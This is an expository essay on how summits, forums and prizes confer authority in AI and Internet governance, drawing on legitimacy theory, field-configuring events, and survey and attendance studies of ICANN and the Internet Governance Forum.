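# How Forums, Awards and Elite Meetings Confer Authority in AI Governance

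## How a meeting or a prize can make someone an authority

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements meant to control how artificial intelligence develops and is used. Parliaments and regulators write the binding rules, but much of the debate about what those rules should contain takes place at gatherings that cannot bind anyone, such as United Nations forums, summits of heads of government, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, and closed scientific conferences. These gatherings, and less often prizes, help determine whose opinions ministers seek and whom journalists quote. Observers disagree about whether such gatherings and prizes bring real control over AI developers closer or merely substitute for it.

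In November 2023 the British government, which was hosting the first international summit on AI safety, chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI. His team published its findings in time for the next two summits, in Seoul and Paris. Bengio had already shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, so it is hard to tell how much of his present influence comes from the invitation and how much from the work that earned it. The same difficulty comes up with almost everyone else who has risen this way.

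### Legitimacy and its audiences

Someone has authority on a question when other people defer to them about it because of their office, expertise or reputation. Legitimacy is the belief among those people that an actor has a right to exercise authority and uses it properly. The idea that rule rests on such beliefs as well as on force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) builds on it in a survey of opinion about ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names.

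As Jongen and Scholte explain, people who regard an institution as legitimate tend to follow its rules even when they dislike its leaders or lose out from a particular decision, so the institution needs less coercion. An AI summit has no police or courts, so if it influences a company or state that did not already agree with it, belief in its legitimacy is probably the main reason.

The definition also implies that people and institutions are legitimate only to particular audiences. Jongen and Scholte say the question is always "legitimacy in whose eyes", and for the one institution they study, they distinguish the board, the staff, regular participants, informed outsiders, the wider political and business elite, and a general public that has mostly never heard of it. The two hundred people who attend a meeting of AI experts may have complete confidence in it even if it means nothing to a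 legislator.

People also hold the belief for different reasons. In *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of the literature on organisations, Suchman (1995) sorted these into three types. Legitimacy is pragmatic when it rests on the audience's self-interest, moral when it rests on approval in principle, and cognitive when people find the organisation easy to understand or have stopped questioning it. A forum can have all three kinds of legitimacy with different audiences. A technology company might value Davos for the customers it meets there, a campaigner might think it right that executives should have to face critics, and a television producer might send a crew every January because it is the usual practice.

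Whether the belief is justified is a separate question. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, points out that scholars use "legitimacy" both for an audience's perception that an actor meets the audience's expectations and for the actor actually meeting them. Suppose the public expects a panel on AI safety to be independent of AI companies and believes that it is, not knowing that a company pays the panel's staff. The panel is legitimate in the first sense but not the second. The expectations may also be poor. If people want only famous names on a panel, a panel of celebrities meets their expectations. A survey can establish what people believe, but finding out whether they are right requires examining the panel's accounts, methods and record.

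Disputes over whether a forum deserves its authority usually concern who takes part, how the forum conducts its business, or what it achieves. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Supporters of multistakeholder arrangements, in which companies, civil society, technical experts and academics take part alongside governments, often claim all three. In Jongen and Scholte's summary, they hold that such arrangements are "more democratic, effective, and fair" than bargaining between governments, while opponents complain of amateurism, capture by special interests and a lack of accountability. But a forum can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the others. A summit may include a hundred countries and achieve nothing, while six unelected specialists may write an excellent safety test. A forum can also satisfy people about participation for years without anyone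 asking for results, which is roughly what critics of AI forums complain of.

### Networks and epistemic communities

The same people keep attending these meetings. Stone (2008), in *Global Public Policy, Transnational Policy Communities, and Their Networks*, compared international policymaking to the agora of ancient Athens, the public square for trade, law and politics. A few citizens proposed motions, others listened and voted, and many stayed at home. Stone finds the modern equivalents of the active few among government officials who deal directly with their foreign counterparts, staff of international organisations, and a mixed group of consultants, foundation officers, business leaders, scientists, think-tank pundits and NGO executives. Individuals increasingly build careers across all of these groups.

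A transnational policy network consists of people from governments, firms, universities and NGOs in several countries who repeatedly work on the same policy problem. *Public Policy for Global Problems* explains that "transnational" covers business, civil society and scientists as well as formal dealings between states. Stone notes that these networks can give people with no seat in government a way to take part. But joining takes time and money, which rules out most citizens and many poorer countries, and the networks' technical language and professional credentials keep out many others. The people who edit information and vouch for its credibility become gatekeepers. Stone thinks they arguably have more influence internationally than they would at home, because international institutions are weaker.

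An epistemic community is a narrower group, which Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members must share values that give them a reason to act, and agree about what causes the problems in their field and so about which policies would help. They must also use the same tests to decide whether knowledge is valid, and pursue a common policy project, presumably out of a conviction that human welfare will benefit. Haas did not restrict the term to natural scientists, although according to *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) many people still assume that he did.

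According to Haas, such groups gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government that faces an unfamiliar technical problem, such as a possible threat to the ozone layer, may not know its own interests, so it asks specialists. Their account of causes and consequences shapes what the government thinks its interests are. Officials give them more of the work, and the specialists consolidate their position inside ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. If this happens in several countries at once, national policies start to converge.

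This does not mean that experts govern. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists involved in the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. From that case and earlier ones, Haas concluded that experts could reach this kind of agreement only on issues that were not at the center of politics, and that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects how far governments follow the experts.

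Members of a policy network need only work on the same problem, while members of an epistemic community must also agree about it. People who work on AI governance form a network but not a single epistemic community, because equally distinguished researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to escape human control, and even about what evidence would settle the question. A smaller group, convinced that the danger is serious and that testing and international agreement would reduce it, comes much closer to Haas's description. A rival group that thinks regulators should concentrate on present harms such as discrimination may also come closer. A minister who wants "the experts' view" therefore has to choose between experts, often without the knowledge to do so, and a list of invited speakers or prizewinners makes choosing easy.

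### Field-configuring events

Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, made the case for studying short gatherings that shape how a profession, technology or industry develops; the idea extends naturally to areas of policy. Trade shows, conferences, technology contests and award ceremonies can all be field-configuring events. Lampel and Meyer give them six defining characteristics:

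1. The event brings people from different professions, organisations and places together in one location.
2. It is short, normally between a few hours and a few days.
3. Participants have unstructured opportunities to talk face to face.
4. There is ceremony, and some theatre.
5. Participants exchange information and try to make sense of their field together.
6. The event generates social and reputational resources that people can use elsewhere and for other purposes.

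The first four are true of many large gatherings, including weddings. The sixth is the one that bears on authority, and early bicycle races illustrate it well. Inventors entered their designs, and the rules rewarded only speed, but winning gave a maker a reputation that was also useful where speed didn't matter. The obvious case in AI is the Nobel Prize in Physics that Geoffrey Hinton shared in 2024 for work on neural networks. Newspapers now mention it when they report his opinions on regulation.

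A meeting can make someone an authority without anyone acting in bad faith. The convener calls the meeting, sets its agenda and chooses whom to invite, then publishes the choice. Lampel and Meyer note that printed programmes identify a field's pre-eminent experts, and that attendance lists record names, affiliations and achievements. An editor or a minister's adviser who cannot judge an invitee's work relies on the list instead. So does the organiser of the next conference, whose invitation makes a further one more likely. None of them has to check the basis for the original selection. Sponsors also benefit, because paying for an event associates them with the field.

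Conveners often invite people who are already prominent, so an event must partly record their standing rather than add to it. Bengio, for example, already had a Turing Award. Events probably add the most to the standing of people and organisations in the middle rank, whom specialists know but governments do not.

Events also differ in what Lampel and Meyer call their field mandate. A mandate is strong when key actors grant the event formal authority in some domain, or when the event has a near-monopoly on legitimacy. Their examples are the annual meetings of the American Bar Association and the Grand Challenge, a contest for self-driving vehicles run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An event with a weak mandate is mainly a place to meet, and any effect it has on the field comes through the conversations, cliques and projects that form there, without any collective decision. By this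 test most AI gatherings start out with weak mandates, since nobody has given them formal authority and they compete for the same guests.

Organisers do not always get what they planned, either. From 1998 Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, convened planning meetings to win foundation money for people who gave American charities technical help with computers. The meetings led up to a three-day conference at Kykuit in New York, where Stuart meant to launch a national strategy. According to Lampel and Meyer's summary of a study by Paul-Brian McInerney, the foundation officers there moved their support from Stuart to Npower, an organisation backed by Microsoft, and Stuart lost his position.

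*Field-Configuring Events* (Schüßler, Grabher and Müller-Seitz, 2015) reports a frequent complaint that the concept of field-configuring events lacks focus and so explains little. It also notes that researchers have favoured events with strong mandates, such as the Olympic Games. Much of the evidence therefore comes from events that scholars picked for their importance, which limits what it can show about ordinary conferences. One exception in the review is a study of the main series of climate policy conferences, whose mandate became less clear as the series spread across many overlapping fields.

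### How a consensus conference ended a dispute

For a study that Lampel and Meyer published in the same journal issue as their essay, Raghu Garud attended three conferences to follow a dispute over the design of cochlear implants. These devices give deaf people a sense of sound by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve. In the 1980s, one camp backed a device with a single electrode and another backed devices with several.

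The first was the 1985 meeting of the American Academy of Otolaryngology, the association of ear, nose and throat surgeons. A bitter dispute broke out there, and again in 1987 at the American Speech Language and Hearing Association. Neither meeting resolved it, because a professional society's conference gives each side a platform and has no procedure for declaring a winner. The camps could not appeal to official criteria either, because the US medical agencies' general guidelines were open to conflicting readings and each organisation read them in favour of its own technology. The comparison also depended on what was measured, since a single electrode was the simpler device and its supporters could argue that it was safer, while several electrodes promised better understanding of speech.

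In 1988 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, held what it called a consensus conference. For these meetings, the agency chose a panel of people who were not advocates for either side. The panel heard the evidence in public, questioned the speakers and wrote a statement, all within about three days. The 1988 statement cautiously favored several electrodes, at least for adults. Lampel and Meyer call the word "consensus" a euphemism, which is understandable because a third party's ruling ended the quarrel.

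From then on, supporters of the multi-electrode device could cite a government-sponsored document as well as their own trials. 3M, which had sold the single-electrode implant, left the business around the end of the decade, and multi-electrode implants became the norm. The conference may not deserve much credit for this, since evidence for several electrodes was building up anyway and 3M might well have left without the statement. Still, the history suggests that presenting the evidence was not enough to settle the argument at the first two meetings, and that it ended at the meeting where someone had the authority to end it.

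The panel turned out to have backed the better technology, so the deference it received was justified. But a panel with worse judgement, or one whose members the makers had picked, would have had the same official status. AI developers and outside researchers now disagree in a similar way about which tests show that a model is safe, and whoever appoints the people who choose the tests will have a large say in the answer.

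### What an award ceremony does to a field

Prizes work differently. Anand and Watson (2004), in *Tournament rituals in the evolution of fields*, studied the Grammy Awards, the American recording industry's annual prizes, over a long period using several methods. They found that the ceremony does four things at once. It distributes prestige in a live performance, and its highly charged form draws the whole field's attention to one place. It exposes conflicts over who legitimately belongs in the field and helps resolve them. It also strengthens the links between industry participants who compete for much of the rest of the year.

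Rap music offers an example of a conflict over belonging. The Recording Academy, which gives the Grammys, awarded its first prize for rap in 1989 but did not televise the presentation. The winners, DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince, boycotted the ceremony along with other nominees. The boycott drew news coverage to the fact that rap had a category but still lacked equal treatment.

Prizes can create new categories of work. Lampel and Meyer, citing Anand and Watson, credit the Grammys with generating new musical genres that changed the direction of the music business. N. Anand and Brittany Jones found that the Booker Prize, the British award for fiction, similarly made postcolonial fiction a distinct category. The Booker's organisers deliberately stirred up controversy to support their claim that the prize was innovative.

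An award can help define a field as well as rank the people in it, because its categories set out what people can be good at. A body that starts giving a prize for leadership in AI governance is claiming that such leadership exists and that the body is competent to recognise it. Such awards are recognition prizes, which reward past achievement. The DARPA contest, by contrast, set its problem in advance, and anyone could see whether a vehicle had finished the course. Recognition prizes have no such test, so the winner's claim depends on the quality of the judges.

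Music is an imperfect guide to policy because a singer who wins a Grammy goes on making records, which is what the judges assessed. A scientist who wins a research prize and then advises a government on licensing has moved to a subject the judges did not assess.

### Oversight, displacement and three questions

Influence over reputations is different from influence over AI developers. Substantive oversight means checks that can change what a developer does, such as testing, audits, disclosure duties, licences and penalties. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces, does not meet that standard by itself, but it may if someone with access checks the promise and the company faces consequences for breaking it.

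Displacement occurs when a venue absorbs attention, effort or political credit that would otherwise have gone to substantive oversight. For example, a minister who has just announced a summit declaration may feel less need for a bill. Stone, citing Tony Porter and Karsten Ronit, observes that international policymaking involves far more time and effort on convening, debating and negotiating than on enforcement. Stone attributes this to authority being absent or constantly contested at the international level. This explanation supports defenders of AI forums, though critics could take the same pattern as evidence of displacement. If no enforcer exists, the time diplomats spend talking is not taken from enforcement, and they have to rely on persuasion.

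The disagreement is about what would have happened without the summit. The absence of a law after a summit is weak evidence that the summit displaced one, since most years without a summit also pass without a law. Better evidence would be a bill that lost its sponsors after the event, a minister who cited a company's pledge as a reason not to legislate, or staff and money that moved from an inspectorate to a conference secretariat. Defenders who credit a forum with a later law likewise need to show that its drafters took something from the forum.

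In sport, a meeting led to a new authority. *Field-Configuring Events as Temporary Sites for Institutional Change in Sport* (Read, Skinner and colleagues, 2020) uses newspaper articles and archival documents to study the 1999 Lausanne conference on doping, which the International Olympic Committee convened during a bribery scandal of its own. The conference produced a declaration that upset the existing arrangements, and the World Anti-Doping Agency, a standing body backed by drug tests, was created later that year. Read and colleagues found that an actor trying to preserve the old order can fail if its own legitimacy is in question when the event takes place, and that bringing like-minded people together can create a consensus that encourages them to break with that order. The committee's weak position seems to have helped bring about the new agency.

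Three questions make it possible to compare venues as unlike one another as a UN panel and a Nobel committee.

*Who chooses the participants or the winners?* The foundation officers at Kykuit and the agency that appointed the implant panel influenced the result more than most of the speakers did. Useful evidence includes published criteria, the names of the selectors, and the source of the money.

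The standing people gain from a meeting or a prize is visible in their later invitations, seats on official bodies and citations by governments, which have to be compared with what they had before. It also matters which audience is impressed.

Another question is whether the meeting changes what developers do, or what somebody can make them do. A declaration alone does not count as such a change. This question takes the longest of the three to answer, and the AI summits date only from 2023, whereas ICANN has existed since 1998.

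## The Internet Governance Forum and ICANN

Multistakeholder bodies have dealt with the Internet for more than 25 years, long enough for researchers to count who attends them and to look for effects. Two of them make a good comparison. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation based in Los Angeles, coordinates the domain name system, which computers use to turn a web address into the number of the machine they need to reach. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, campaigners and engineers discuss Internet policy but make no decisions.

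### One body with contracts and one without

ICANN also oversees the allocation of the numbers themselves and the technical settings that software needs to exchange data. Jongen and Scholte describe how companies, technical experts, civil society groups and individual users each have their own constituency organisations, which make policy together and hold seats on the board. Governments sit on an advisory committee. A staff that numbered 386 in April 2020 carries out the policies.

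Most of ICANN's power comes from contracts. Companies that operate or sell the main generic domains, such as .com, have to sign agreements with ICANN and can lose that business if they break them. In April 2020, after protests from charities that use .org, ICANN's board refused to approve a private equity firm's purchase of the registry that runs the domain, and the sale collapsed.

The IGF has nothing comparable. The UN Secretary-General convenes it, a different country usually hosts it each year, and a Multistakeholder Advisory Group plans the programme. The meeting produces summaries and transcripts, and volunteers working together between meetings sometimes publish non-binding guidelines.

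Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis's *Multistakeholderism* (2015) classifies governance arrangements by the kinds of actors involved and the authority those actors have over one another. In a hierarchy, one participant can give the others orders. In a polyarchy, several share authority under rules of procedure. In an anarchy, nobody has authority over anybody else, so all cooperation is voluntary. ICANN is closest to a polyarchy, since its constituencies and board each have defined powers, while IGF participants have no authority over one another. People often call both bodies "multistakeholder," a term that describes who takes part but not what authority they have.

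Raymond and DeNardis also divide Internet governance into separate functions, including cybersecurity, the connections between networks, and the rules that private platforms set for their users. Multistakeholder bodies perform only some of these functions, and states or companies handle much of the rest alone.

### The bargain at Tunis

The IGF came out of an argument about ICANN. When the United Nations held its World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, the US government oversaw ICANN's management of the domain name system, and many other governments objected. *Who Do You Think We Are?* (Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer, 2022) recounts that some states wanted to bring the Internet into the ordinary UN system, where only states decide, while companies and civil society groups wanted a larger role for themselves. The delegations also disagreed about whether Internet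 governance meant only the technical management of names and numbers or also included spam, cybercrime and electronic commerce. A UN working group proposed the broad definition that diplomats still use, under which governments, companies and civil society all develop and apply shared rules "in their respective roles".

The agreement reached at Tunis, known as the Tunis Agenda, was a compromise. ICANN kept its role, and the US government kept its oversight. The dissatisfied governments got a promise of "enhanced cooperation", a process in which all governments would settle public policy for the Internet on an equal footing. The agreement also provided for a new forum, which could make recommendations about emerging issues where appropriate but had no oversight function and no power to bind anyone. The forum has met every year since 2006. The working groups that the UN later set up on enhanced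 cooperation never agreed on how it should work.

This looks a good deal like displacement. Governments that had demanded control of the domain name system got an annual conference instead, and the American role lasted another eleven years. But the United States would not have handed the system to an intergovernmental body in 2005 even without the forum. It is also unclear whether government control would have meant better oversight, since some of the states that wanted it most censored the Internet at home.

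The UN renewed the forum's temporary mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, and each time its supporters had to justify its existence. That ended on 17 December 2025, when the UN completed its twenty-year review of the summits. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted without a vote, makes the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs continues to host its secretariat.

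The IGF became permanent before its long-term funding was settled. The resolution calls for appropriate staff and resources, and it invites the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way of funding the forum before the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. The forum must now report each year on its efforts to broaden participation and produce more useful results. The Assembly also asked UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account in their own work, but it did not give the forum power to make rules.

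The argument from Tunis returned in the last weeks of the negotiation. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights and technology advocacy group, members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly shaped decisions that affected them. The European Union and others wanted to protect the multistakeholder model. The two sides disagreed over a proposal to reserve a segment of the forum for governments, and compromised on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Each side can interpret that phrase differently, so the organisers will have to decide how much the other stakeholders may do in the dialogue.

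### Who attends, and who plans the programme

Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer found that about 60% of those who attended the IGF in person each year between 2006 and 2019 were newcomers, despite a common complaint that the same people go every year. They used the forum's public attendance lists, removed duplicates and standardised the names of organisations, and counted 18,968 individuals from 7,326 organisations. Ten thousand people came only once, and just three attended every meeting.

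Newer figures are similar. *Net Effects*, a study of the forum's influence by Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues (2024), reports that newcomers made up more than half of participants from 2018 to 2023. The IGF counted 67% newcomers at its 2021 meeting in Poland, where most of the 10,371 registered participants took part remotely. Judged by its share of newcomers, the forum is much more open than a club.

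The newcomers are not evenly spread across the world, though. Eastern Europeans accounted for 32% of participants at the Polish meeting, and people from Latin America and the Caribbean for 6%. Caeiro and colleagues found that holding the IGF in a region strongly increases participation from that region. Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer's data suggested that distance explained less of the drop-out among newcomers than they had expected. They had assumed that many newcomers were locals who stopped attending once the meeting moved to another continent.

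Tjahja and colleagues also tracked people who came back with a different employer. Over the fourteen meetings, 67 people moved from civil society to the private sector, 56 from government to civil society, and 45 from the technical community to civil society. Another 23 moved from government to intergovernmental organisations, and 23 moved the other way. They regard this as substantial mobility and call for research on "revolving doors". Each flow is small next to the nearly 19,000 attendees, but the better comparison is with people who attended more than once, since only they could be recorded as having moved. In any profession, one would expect some of them to change employers over fourteen years.

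The stakeholder groups are themselves vague. Participants choose a group when they register, and colleagues often choose different ones. Staff of GIZ, the German government's development agency, variously registered as government, civil society, private sector, technical community and intergovernmental organisation. People from ICANN registered in three groups. Another 1,095 participants listed more than one affiliation, although the form allowed only one stakeholder group. The lists also include translators and other staff who ran the event, and students who came to learn and often counted as civil society. Of the 473 people whom Tjahja and colleagues placed in academia at the 2019 meeting, about half were students or others who were there mainly to learn. If registration data show that civil society made up a third of a meeting, that figure may therefore be misleading about the interests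 present.

Most people at any IGF have not been before, so the meeting is not simply the same group gathering each year. A more plausible criticism is that a smaller group of regulars runs a meeting that many others attend only once or twice. The attendance lists cannot show whether this is true. Tjahja and colleagues distinguish attendance from active participation, and they did not study what people do in the sessions. Someone who comes once and listens to a dozen panels has attended an open meeting without influencing it. High turnover may even strengthen the regulars, who know how to get a proposal accepted and whom to ask for help.

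The Multistakeholder Advisory Group has the most say over the agenda. Anyone may propose a workshop, and the group debates and ranks the proposals. It also works with the UN secretariat to arrange the opening sessions and the high-level tracks for ministers and executives. Formally the group only advises the Secretary-General, who appoints its members and has also set up a separate Leadership Panel of prominent figures. The host government has influence too, since it pays for much of the event. In 2023 half the advisory group's members were women, but gender balance is weak evidence of whether the members come from a narrow circle. One of the three people who attended every meeting up to 2019, Lynn St. Amour, had registered at different times as affiliated with the Internet Society, a consultancy and the advisory group itself.

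A better test of the closed-club charge would be to compare the names on the advisory group and main panels with the attendance lists, count how often the same people recur, and examine which proposals the group rejected. The selection rules do discourage exclusivity. Under the 2023 call for proposals, reviewers would look for a mix of regions, genders, stakeholder groups and young people among the speakers. But these rules cover only workshop speakers, and the people who apply them have much more influence than any one speaker.

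### What 529 participants and 860 outsiders thought

ICANN has tried unusually hard to persuade people that it is legitimate, and Jongen and Scholte studied how well it has succeeded. Between October 2018 and July 2019, they and their assistants interviewed 529 people who take part in Internet governance. The interviewees were all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board from 2015 to 2018, 132 of the 182 staff members invited (72.5%), 305 people from a random sample of 741 (41.2%) in ICANN's "community", the volunteers who make its policies, and 62 of the 180 "informed outsiders" invited, who were active in Internet governance but not at ICANN.

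Respondents rated their confidence in ICANN's current workings from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high), with 2 as moderate. Staff averaged 3.11, board members 3.00, the community 2.45 and informed outsiders 2.18. Confidence was lower in groups further from the centre of ICANN, and the differences were statistically significant except for the small one between board and staff. The researchers gave the board and staff less weight in combined figures because they had interviewed such a large share of them.

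The ratings for other institutions are more interesting because the informed outsiders regularly attend the IGF. All ratings in this table from Jongen and Scholte use the same 0 to 4 scale.

| Institution | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders (IGF regulars) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries, which hand out Internet addresses | 2.99 | 2.28 |
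| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Respondent's own government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | 1.50 | 1.71 |

People at ICANN rated their own institution at about 2.5 and the IGF at 2.0, while IGF regulars gave nearly the reverse ratings. The second group had only 62 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. People trust the meeting they attend, either because they have seen it work or because those who distrust it have stopped going. Both groups gave their highest rating to the engineers' standards body, which has no formal role for states and whose results anyone can test by running the software.

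Jongen and Scholte also point out that ICANN insiders trust institutions less the more states are involved in them, and that this sample clearly prefers multistakeholder arrangements to state-led ones. This is not surprising, because the people in the sample have chosen to spend their time in multistakeholder arrangements. A sample of telecommunications ministers might well have ranked the two the other way round.

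A separate survey of people further removed from ICANN drew responses from 860 leading figures in government, political parties, business, the media, research and civil society, or 31.8% of those approached. It covered Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, along with a group from international organisations. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, are not directly comparable with those above. ICANN averaged 1.70, fifth out of fourteen global institutions and slightly ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The World Health Organization scored much higher. But 49.7% of respondents gave no rating for ICANN or said they did not know.

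That last figure probably matters more than the average. Crudely converted to percentages of each scale's maximum, confidence in ICANN was 57% among general elites who had an opinion and 55% among informed outsiders. The different wording makes this a rough comparison, but it suggests that confidence does not keep falling with distance from ICANN. Awareness does fall, and Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN.

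The elites' views also varied a lot by country. Americans gave ICANN 1.93 and Russians 1.91, which is odd given the Russian government's long hostility to it, although 56.5% of the Russians had no opinion. South Africans gave it 1.29 and Filipinos 1.27. Within ICANN, however, participants from sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 on the 0 to 4 scale and those from East, South and Southeast Asia 2.83, both higher than Europeans at 2.42. Jongen and Scholte had expected people from regions with less influence to be less satisfied. They suggest that they were not because ICANN may have won them over by spending money since 2012 to bring in participants from underrepresented regions. Self-selection could also explain it, since people in the Philippines or South Africa who think ICANN is a waste of time have little reason to join.

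### What "confidence" measures

Jongen and Scholte use confidence as a stand-in for legitimacy. Political scientists commonly do this, and it has the advantage that interviewees in several countries understand the question. But confidence matches legitimacy only loosely. Someone might be confident that ICANN will keep the domain name system running and still think that a Californian corporation has no right to run it for the whole world, or might accept ICANN's right to do so but have little confidence in its current leaders.

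The question's wording also makes the answers harder to interpret. Legitimacy is supposed to survive dislike of particular leaders and decisions, but Jongen and Scholte asked Internet governance participants about ICANN's "current workings", which invites people to think of the latest budget or quarrel. Legitimacy and opinions of ICANN's recent conduct are surely related, but we can't tell from a single number how much it reflects each.

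Confidence scores for the IGF are hard to interpret because the interviewers asked about each institution's workings in policy development, and the IGF does not develop policy in the ordinary sense. A respondent might give it a 2 because they admire it as a place to talk but doubt that it achieves anything, or because they think it mediocre at everything. About 16% of respondents did not feel able to judge it.

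The survey shows that people in the field broadly accept ICANN, that their acceptance does not differ sharply by region or stakeholder group, and that few outsiders know what ICANN is. The staff's high rating is harder to interpret, because they know the most about how ICANN works but are also its employees.

### Whether the governing happens somewhere else

*Where Is the Governance in Internet Governance?* (2013), by Michel van Eeten and Milton Mueller, argued that research under the label "Internet governance" had concentrated too narrowly on a few institutions that used the label themselves, chiefly ICANN, the world summit and the IGF. They pointed out that the IGF in particular governs nothing. Researchers in telecommunications policy, the economics of information security and cyberlaw were studying decisions that do shape what people can do online, but they rarely called this Internet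 governance. For example, an Internet provider has to decide whether to disconnect a customer whose computer is spreading viruses, and network operators negotiate privately over carrying each other's traffic. Thousands of organisations make such choices with little formal coordination, and van Eeten and Mueller wanted the field to study these decisions.

Part of the explanation is that forums are easier to study. A forum publishes its programme, transcripts and list of participants, and it welcomes academics, whereas the terms on which two networks exchange traffic are often confidential or never written down. The same bias could easily affect research on AI governance, because summit declarations are public and the meetings where companies decide to release models are not.

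Jeanette Hofmann, Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz replied in *Between Coordination and Regulation* (2017) that Internet governance does happen far beyond the official institutions, but that the field still lacked a consistent idea of what governance was. Defining it as deliberate steering would exclude much of the scattered activity that interested van Eeten and Mueller, because nobody steers it, while defining it as any process that produces order would include almost everything. Hofmann and her colleagues instead defined governance as "reflexive coordination". People coordinate all the time through habits, contracts and technical routines. Governance begins at what they call critical moments, when a routine stops working or becomes controversial and the people involved have to coordinate about how they coordinate. They use "regulation" more narrowly, for targeted attempts by public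 or private bodies to influence how others behave.

Under this definition, the IGF can be a site of governance without deciding anything, as long as people use it to reconsider a routine that has become a problem. A panel that repeats familiar positions on digital inclusion to an audience that already agrees does not count, because it is not a critical moment for anybody. Van Eeten and Mueller's complaint still partly applies, since the person who has to change the routine is usually not at the forum where it is discussed.

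In *Multi-Stakeholderism in Internet Governance* (2016), Hofmann asked why the multistakeholder idea is so popular and argued that it works as a fiction, a story that turns messy and contradictory practices into a coherent account of people around the world governing together. According to this story, multistakeholder bodies represent the whole world, make up for the lack of democracy above the level of the state, and may produce better rules. In practice they fall well short of this. But a fiction in Hofmann's sense is not a lie, and it can change conduct when enough people act as though it were true, much as members of parliament behave differently because they are supposed to speak for the nation.

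The IGF is supposed to represent every stakeholder group, so its registration form makes each participant pick one, the secretariat publishes the totals, and workshop organisers look for speakers from missing categories or regions. As a result, a company's lobbyist can end up on a panel with a campaigner from Nairobi whom the company would never otherwise have invited. But organisers can also make a panel appear representative just by filling the categories. The published percentages then serve as evidence of representation, even though one organisation can appear in five categories, as the German development agency's staff did.

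### Looking for effects

The most detailed case for the IGF's influence is a study by Caeiro and colleagues, which the British government commissioned ahead of the UN review. They used AI tools to search more than 1,500 IGF documents and interviewed 48 people with extensive experience of the forum. The interviewees rated their support for renewing its mandate at an average of 4.9 out of 5. One of the researchers, Chris Buckridge, had published an article in 2021 arguing that the IGF was needed "now more than ever". The findings may still be right, but the study is best read as an argument in the IGF's favour, and its claims need checking separately.

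Its main example is Internet exchange points in Africa, which are facilities where local networks pass traffic directly to each other. Without one, an email between two people in the same city may travel through Europe, which is slow and expensive. Africa had 19 exchange points in 2010, 46 in 2020 and 53 in 2023. Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF a key driver of this growth. In their account, panels at the global meetings explained the benefits from about 2007. Regional meetings then turned to funding, and one regional organiser won a grant to develop exchange points. At national meetings, competing operators who did not trust each other met on neutral ground, and regulators clarified whether an exchange point needed a licence.

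The steps are plausible, because exchange points depend on the kind of trust that repeated meetings can build. The evidence that the forum caused the growth is weaker. It consists mainly of interviewees' recollections and counts of how often IGF reports mentioned the subject. Over the same years African Internet traffic grew enormously, new undersea cables reached the continent, and the African Union ran its own programme to set up exchange points with money from Luxembourg and the European Union. Any of these could have produced much of the increase. It would help to know whether countries that held national forums acquired exchange points sooner than similar countries that did not. Participants in a session at the 2018 meeting reported that discussions at Bosnia's national forum had led to an exchange point being set up there, a claim that ought to be easy to check.

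The evidence is better for community networks, which are small networks that villages or neighbourhoods own and run themselves, often because no commercial provider will serve them. After the 2015 meeting, researchers and campaigners formed the Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity within the IGF, and the coalition published a manual. When Brazil's telecommunications regulator recognised community networks in 2020, its announcement cited the manual. Most accounts of a meeting's influence lack this kind of documented link between the forum and the officials who made the decision.

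Caeiro and colleagues also list Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico as countries that used feedback from these discussions in their licensing rules. Mexico is a doubtful example, because its telecommunications law created licences for social and community use in 2014, before the coalition existed. A Mexican organisation, Rhizomatica, was one of the coalition's leading members, so at least some of the influence probably ran from Mexico to the IGF. That would still be useful, because a regulator in Nairobi could learn at the forum that a scheme had worked in Oaxaca.

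The most consequential claim concerns the end of American oversight of the domain name system. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up this role and asked the Internet community to plan the transition. The precedent was poor, since the United States and 55 other countries had walked out of a 2012 UN telecommunications conference or refused to sign its treaty. This time the parties agreed, and in autumn 2016 ICANN took over the role with no government supervising it.

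Several of Caeiro and colleagues' interviewees think the agreement would have failed without the IGF. The African regional forum discussed the announcement within four months, and the organisers of that September's global meeting in Istanbul rearranged the programme to add a main session on it. A North American official recalled talking casually with people from every side at the forum and then reflecting their views in policy recommendations. This is fairly strong testimony, because it comes from someone who helped shape the result. Caeiro and colleagues also found that the subject suddenly disappeared from the forum's annual reports after 2016, and they take this as a sign that everyone had accepted the outcome. That inference is harder to accept, because people also stop discussing a decision when they can no longer change it.

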